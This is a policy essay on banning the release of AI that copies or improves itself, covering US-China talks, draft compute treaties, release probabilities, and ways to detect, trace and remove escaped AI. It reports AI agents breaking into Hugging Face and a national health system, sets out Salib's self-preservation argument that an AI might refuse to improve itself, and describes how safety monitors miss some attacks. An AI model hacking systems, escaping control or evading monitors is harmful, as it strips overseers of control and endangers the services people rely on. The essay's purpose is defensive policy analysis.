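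A foreign company's AI had broken into a national health system, and the Australian government had gone months without knowing. If governments had a strong instinct to forbid AI outside human control, this kind of event should have triggered it. Australia's response partly supports this prediction, since the government took offence at the loss of control even though the damage was small. But penalties and a duty to report could satisfy an official who was angry about the intrusion and late notification, without a ban on systems that improve or copy themselves.

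### The United States and China

A ban on building superintelligence is unlikely to last unless both the United States and China join it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

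The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. Many experts first blamed the Hugging Face break-in on a foreign government. If a similar attack hit a power grid, quickly asking the other side what it knew could prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, the Chinese government proposed that AI should remain "always under human control". Freeman Dyson had used the same words in a 1972 forecast about self-reproducing machines.

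Agreeing on this principle requires little of either government, because neither wants AI that it can't control. The agreement would mean more if it named something that companies may not do. In September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a practical start.

### Might an AI refuse to improve itself?

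Both bills treat self-improvement as a step towards disaster. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks that this step is less likely than most people assume. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns the usual argument for AI risk on the AI itself:

1. Humans have reason to fear a more capable AI, because its goals may differ from theirs and it will want resources and self-preservation whatever its goals are.
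2. A more capable AI threatens a less capable AI for the same reasons, even if the weaker one created it.
3. An AI that understood this would not improve itself until it knew how to keep the improved version loyal to its own goals.
4. That is a hard problem for an AI too, so most such systems would hold back.

An AI doesn't necessarily benefit from copying its goal into its successor. Salib imagines an AI that earns credit for every paper clip it makes. If it builds a more capable AI with the same instruction, the new system earns credit only for the clips it makes itself. The original then has to compete for steel with a more capable system.

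The outcome depends on the order in which AI becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and solve the problem of loyalty. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger might go ahead, while one that recognised the danger first would wait until it had solved the loyalty problem. Salib argues that the safer orders are much more likely, since roughly human intelligence is enough to recognise the danger but not to solve the problem. He also thinks AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can. He predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time at about the human level.

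If Salib is right, lawmakers who concentrate on runaway self-improvement may neglect more likely dangers. He still wants lawmakers to address AI risks, but to put more effort into those that need no self-improvement, such as AI systems that hack, deceive people or control weapons.

This argument is hard to apply to the bills because, at present, people decide whether to use AI to build better AI. Anthropic used its models to help build better successors, whether or not the models wanted them. The British draft punishes people who automate AI research, regardless of what the AI would prefer. If an AI refused to help with research that its owners had ordered, they would have a different control problem.

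Evolution is another difficulty for Salib, because a small minority of agents that don't hold back may come to outnumber the rest. Suppose 1% of the self-copying agents in an open environment are willing to improve themselves, their copies inherit this willingness, and improvement lets them leave 10% more copies per generation than the others. After 100 generations they would make up about 99% of the population. The cautious majority could prevent this only by finding and stopping the minority, which is the task human regulators would face.

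The argument is also weaker for small changes. An agent that adds a useful note to its memory is hardly creating a rival. But it might make a thousand such changes, none of which seemed dangerous, and end up very different from the original system.

Salib's objection therefore weakens the case for treating self-improvement as the main danger, but it barely affects the case for a ban on release, because an agent that escapes and hacks into hospitals is dangerous even if it never improves.

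### Does a ban hand the lead to rivals?

According to Cappelletti, a central argument against sweeping restrictions is the fear that China would continue while the United States slowed down. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The American bill is open to this objection because its pause would begin at once, before any other country had agreed to one. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and the pause lasts two years while the new department hires staff and writes rules. A rival that kept up its pace would catch up after eight months and be 16 months ahead by the end. A pause would also hold back more progress as AI speeds up research. If research moved twice as fast, a two-year pause would delay what used to be four years of progress.

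Sanders answers that the two countries can make a deal. He compares the problem to the nuclear arms race, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated a treaty despite their opposed ideologies. His bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence in other countries. But the Reagan-Gorbachev treaty eliminated missiles that each side could count, and neither side disarmed first in the hope that the other would follow.

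Sobel's more fundamental reply is that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control. If he is right, the first country to build it would not win anything. Trump's argument depends on the assumption that the winner would control it. The two sides disagree less about China than about whether anyone can control superintelligence, and a government that is unsure may race anyway for fear that a rival will manage to control it.

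A British ban would do little to slow the race because, as the Commons committee points out, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. It would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent that could move the work elsewhere. When Monterey County banned trials of ice-minus bacteria, the company moved them to another part of California. Supporters of the bill see it as a first step towards a treaty, and Ben Lake, the Welsh MP who led the November debate, wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to pursue one.

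The rivalry argument is much weaker against a ban on releasing AI that improves or copies itself. A government that wants to lead in AI wants systems it can control. A system that nobody can recall gives its country of origin no lasting advantage and may attack that country's own computers first. The United States could forbid such releases now, and its companies could continue nearly all their research.

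Open-weight models are the exception. Companies publish model weights to win users, and no one can reverse the release. The Commons committee expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed their adoption around the world. If a ban on release covered any published model that users could turn into a self-improving agent, China's developers would lose a large part of their business, and China would have a strong reason to reject the ban. Narayan and Sobel reached opposite conclusions about what one country can do. Narayan said that Britain cannot be "an isolated island" because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly.

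## What enforcing a ban on released AI would take

If the United States, China and most other countries agreed to ban the release of AI that copies or improves itself, they would have to prevent releases, notice any that happened anyway, find out who was responsible and remove the copies. The most detailed plans deal mainly with prevention. Like the bills of September 2026, they also aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

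### A treaty that controls chips

An early plan, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote 15 articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence. Their agreement has four main parts:

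- *Training.* The agreement bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and anyone may carry out smaller ones. Models that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10^23 operations of further training.
- *Chips.* Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site, where inspectors check what it is doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory onwards.
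- *Research.* The agreement restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors may interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in companies.
- *Violations.* Governments start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they may sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed.

The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so training a banned model on them would be impractical.

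Chips are much easier to inspect than software. Scher (2025) estimated in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. One H100 chip uses roughly as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require inspectors to find clusters of as few as 17 chips, but they acknowledge that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000.

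By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls to a third every year. After five years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, too few to require reporting, and 16 H100s could train it in three days. The agreement restricts research to prevent this, but Scher calls checking those restrictions "one of our big question marks".

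Inspectors might be able to keep track of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Their job would be harder if AI did the research, because they would need to know what people were using their models for. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI did not obviously seem able to speed up the path to superintelligence very much. METR's November 2026 estimate that AI was largely responsible for doubling Anthropic's pace suggests that this is no longer true. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from the institute, notes that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and governments have to control how people run it.

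The agreement's inspections also have a political weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Inspecting a suspicious site would require the consent of the whole executive council, which would at first consist of those two countries. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, would let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. The two governments would probably find the newer version easier to accept, but it gives each less assurance that the other is complying. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum.

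### What limits on training miss

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, five times the proposed limit, but it can run on a single H100 chip. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit, and the developers of many of them had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, and the agreement they propose would only prevent large changes to them.

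Like the pause in the American bill, the limits don't cover agents that change only the software around a model, because the agreement defines training as a process that optimises a model's parameters. An agent like OpenClaw could repeatedly rewrite its notes and skills, or copy itself, without doing anything that counts as training.

The limits would therefore slow the arrival of more capable models, but would hardly affect evolving agents built on models people already have. A law covering those agents would have to apply to the whole system, as Rana and Singh's proposed thresholds for evolvable AI do.

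A ban would also need a rule on publishing weights, because developers can't take them back once they are out. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation.

A regulator could require developers to show, before publishing a model, that users can't easily turn it into an agent that copies itself. But a test in 2026 can only use the tools available then. Better software might make the same model much more capable two years later, when withdrawing permission would no longer help. The rule would also do nothing about models already published.

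### The chance that somebody releases one

Suppose that 200 companies, laboratories and individuals are able to release a self-copying AI, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, whether by accident, through bad judgement or on purpose. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one release is:

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

To lower the yearly chance of a release to 10%, governments would have to reduce each actor's yearly risk to about one in 1,900, or reduce the number of actors to about ten. Even then, a release within seven years would be slightly more likely than not.

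The average also doesn't show who causes the risk. Suppose 190 of the 200 are careful, with a 0.1% chance each, and ten are reckless, with an 18.1% chance each. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one release is 89%. If the careful 190 all gave up AI, that chance would fall only to 86%. Rules that companies with good safety teams find easy to follow may therefore achieve very little.

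The actors may not be independent, either. If all 200 used the same containment software and a flaw in it were the only danger, there might be a 1% chance each year that the flaw let all 200 systems out and a 99% chance that none got out. The expected number of releases would still be two a year, but they would come all at once. Imitation doesn't change the chance of a first release, but it makes a second more likely once somebody has released a system and avoided punishment.

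Someone may release a banned AI even if everyone able to do so means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can act alone. Each person estimates the value of the act, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. In effect, the most optimistic person decides for the group. If the act's true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each person has a 16% chance of judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20.

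One example is Thomas Austin, the landowner who imported rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have imported them, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, demand a higher expected benefit before they act alone, or defer to laws and institutions. A ban on release would replace 200 separate judgements with one. But it works only on people willing to obey it, and the landowners released rabbit viruses even though this was illegal.

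Two papers object to the argument. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* holds that the curse weakens when people learn from what others do. A developer who notices that 199 others could have released a similar system, and didn't, has a good reason to reconsider. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting without society's consent. That defense is reasonable for most inventions, because people can abandon the bad ones, but it is much less persuasive for a program that keeps copying itself after its maker has admitted that releasing it was a mistake.

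### Noticing an escape

The developer is usually in the best position to notice an escape early. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a system in which one AI reads another's written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Pausing by default is sensible because an unnecessary pause normally does much less harm than an escape. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is an easy test because the company designed the system after studying that break-in.

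Anthropic's results show how much such monitoring can miss. The company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each run had independently had a 50% chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten. Repeating the check is therefore of little use against attacks that the monitor can't recognise, which are the ones selection would favour. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

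Once an AI has been released, other people have to notice it. Inspectors can tell from a data centre's power use that its chips are busy, but an agent that rents a server looks much like any other customer. Searching for suspicious behaviour produces false alarms. A system that checks ten million sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 will raise 1,000 false alarms daily, and staff would need 500 hours to review them at 30 minutes each.

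Detection may then depend on luck, as it did with the unapproved wheat and petunias. Governments could make detection more likely by requiring developers to report escapes and by protecting employees who reveal escapes their company has concealed.

### Finding who is responsible

In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they had to attribute the attack correctly before they could shape an international response. The 12-day delay in the Hugging Face case makes this finding easy to understand.

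Investigators might recognise a model from its behaviour without knowing who ran it. A company that runs the model as a service can look up the account and close it, but if the model is open-weight, thousands of people may have a copy. A signature on each authorised copy would help investigators rule out law-abiding operators, but it wouldn't identify a person who had never registered.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent an escape even if no inspector is watching. A legislature could make whoever releases a self-copying AI pay for the damage, however careful they were, as American courts generally do with people who keep wild animals. This could deter large companies more than fines do, because the damages can be far higher, as they were for Bayer over its unapproved rice.

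Liability would do less to deter a start-up with $5 million in the bank than a large company, because the start-up couldn't pay for billions of dollars of damage like NotPetya's. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would want to inspect what they insured. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and they have almost no experience of runaway AI. An anonymous hobbyist would have no insurer and might never face a lawsuit.

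Identifying the culprit doesn't remove the copies, as New Zealand learned from its smuggled rabbit virus.

### Removing the copies

In a simple model, each copy of an AI makes new copies at rate *b* and fails by itself at rate *d*, and defenders remove it at rate *r*. The population shrinks only if *r* is greater than *b* − *d*.

An illustrative case starts with 1,000 copies and rates of *b* = 0.10, *d* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.18 a day. Nobody has measured these rates for a real escape. On average, each copy lasts five days and makes a new one every ten days, so it leaves half a successor. The 1,000 copies produce 500 more, those produce 250, and so on, for a total of about 1,000 further copies before the population dies out.

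That would be a success if the copies were identical. But suppose that one new copy in 1,000 is a variant that defenders have trouble detecting, so they remove it at a rate of only 0.03 a day. Such a variant lasts 20 days and leaves two successors on average. The chance that its lineage still dies out early is (*d* + *r*)/*b* = 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The 1,000 further copies would include about one such variant on average, so the chance that at least one of these lineages persists is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

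Defenders can reduce that risk by removing the ordinary copies faster, even if they get no better at finding the variants. At *r* = 0.38, only about 333 further copies appear and the risk falls to about 15%. Delay has the opposite effect. Without removal, the population doubles about every nine days:

| Removal of ordinary copies | Further copies expected | Typical time until the ordinary copies are gone | Chance that an elusive variant persists |
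|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 a day | 1,000 | 66 days | 39% |
| 0.38 a day | 333 | 23 days | 15% |
| 0.18 a day, starting 12 days late | 4,600 | 87 days | Over 90% |

A delay as long as the one in the Hugging Face case would therefore turn a fairly good chance of eradication into a poor one. The model supports both Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning about imperfect control and the reply that eradication can happen faster than adaptation.

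In practice, the rate of removal would vary. A cloud company might delete thousands of copies with one command, and defenders who learned to recognise an elusive variant could start removing it faster. But the last copies of a program tend to be on machines whose owners aren't paying attention, as with the Conficker worm, so removal could also slow down.

### Who could cut off a released AI

Axios points out that AI has no single off switch, because powerful systems run across many computers. But a released AI depends on services that people own, and some of those owners could act within hours.

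*Data centres* have the most direct control. Their operators can switch off servers, and large models need expensive servers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid licence, so that an authority could stop them remotely. Existing versions would need much better protection against tampering, and Scher and colleagues think secure ones would take another two to five years to develop. They also mention that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, though they left this out of their proposed agreement. Each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

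*Cloud companies* rent out much of this hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, so an agreement among a few companies would cover a large part of the market. They could verify their customers' identities, share descriptions of a runaway agent, and all close its accounts at once. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those that train large models. The proposal was aimed at training, whereas a rule against runaway agents would also have to cover small customers, who are much more numerous.

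*Payment companies* can cut off funds to an agent that has to pay its own bills. Banks can freeze its accounts, and the issuers of the main dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze tokens held at a particular address. An agent that ran out of money would stop, as Automaton's agents did. Freezing funds would not work if a person is willing to pay for the agent, or if it runs on computers it has broken into.

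*Software hosts* such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a dangerous program from the place where most people would look for it. This reduces the number of new users, many of whom are merely curious, but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

Companies can also cut off their own agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials an agent needs for its work. Such a switch would be a good requirement for commercial agents, but it can only block credentials the company controls.

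These measures work best together and with preparation. The FBI needed warrants to delete the PlugX malware from American computers, and a cloud company would want to know beforehand whether it could be sued for shutting down an innocent customer. Even without a treaty on superintelligence, governments could settle in advance who may order a shutdown, what evidence an order requires and who compensates a customer shut down by mistake. They could then practise with a harmless program.

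### Last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider measures that would otherwise be absurd. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looking for options with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then the effect would be uncertain, because ordinary buildings give some protection, and a metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold. The attack could also cripple the power grids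 that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hardly more practical. The network has more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned undersea cables, and its designers built it to keep working if many of them fail. The United States has the most influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers have their headquarters there. Vermeer doubts that disrupting this system would stop a capable AI. At best, a shutdown would keep the AI from spreading further, and people would then have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

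Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI, using "hunter/killer" programs that would search for copies and delete them. These programs might have an advantage, because governments could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could seize. But a program restricted enough for people to keep control of it may be too weak to win.

Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the resources that the rogue AI needs. To compete, they would have to copy and modify themselves, so governments would be releasing the kind of system that the ban forbids. He would ideally include a kill switch, but regards it as optional because the rogue AI might exploit it. The well-meant Welchia worm caused trouble, which is a reason for caution.

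Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and focus on preventing one. He assumes an extremely capable AI that no longer needs people to maintain its hardware, so his conclusion does not apply to every escape. If authorities know which data centre a rogue AI is using, he thinks they would do better to cut the power there. Governments are far more likely to face that situation first, and they can prepare for it cheaply.

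### The cost to privacy and open research

Monitoring large clusters of chips would intrude more on companies than on individuals, few of whom own $500,000 worth of chips. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, inspectors would get supervised access to the data behind every medium-sized training run. That data might include medical or banking records. Former AI researchers might have to tell inspectors where they work and what they are working on.

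If training kept getting cheaper, governments would eventually have to choose between monitoring home computers and giving up on complete control. Scher and colleagues say this monitoring would not be morally desirable, and they doubt that it is possible. Small models already run on ordinary laptops, which makes this a serious problem for anyone who demands absolute control over AI reproduction.

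Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse their system to gain power, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is near and someone could control it. Supporters of a narrow ban on release can't use this argument, so they must justify the ban's surveillance solely by the risk of an escape.

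Restrictions on research could also be illegal in the United States. Scher concludes that the law is still ambiguous and discusses two cases that might have settled it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before a higher court could rule. In the 1990s a challenge to export controls on encryption software ended without a Supreme Court decision, although people often cite it to show that the Constitution protects computer code as speech.

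Cutting off payments has its own dangers. In December 2010, without a court order, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue. A system for freezing an AI's money within an hour could freeze a person's just as quickly, so it would need a fast appeals process and a judge's approval soon after each freeze.

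Limits on open-weight models would take a tool away from people who defend against AI, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July. Many kinds of safety research also require access to a model's weights, and outside researchers might need the developer's permission to get it if nobody could publish the weights. Governments could reduce these losses by restricting only the few models that fail a test for dangerous autonomy, and by giving approved researchers access to those models.

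The economic cost depends mostly on how broad the ban is. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company's shares exaggerates the difference, but AI is clearly the much larger industry. A halt to training would affect most of that industry. A rule that commercial agents must have an owner and a working off switch, and be unable to rent servers without approval, would cost the industry very little.
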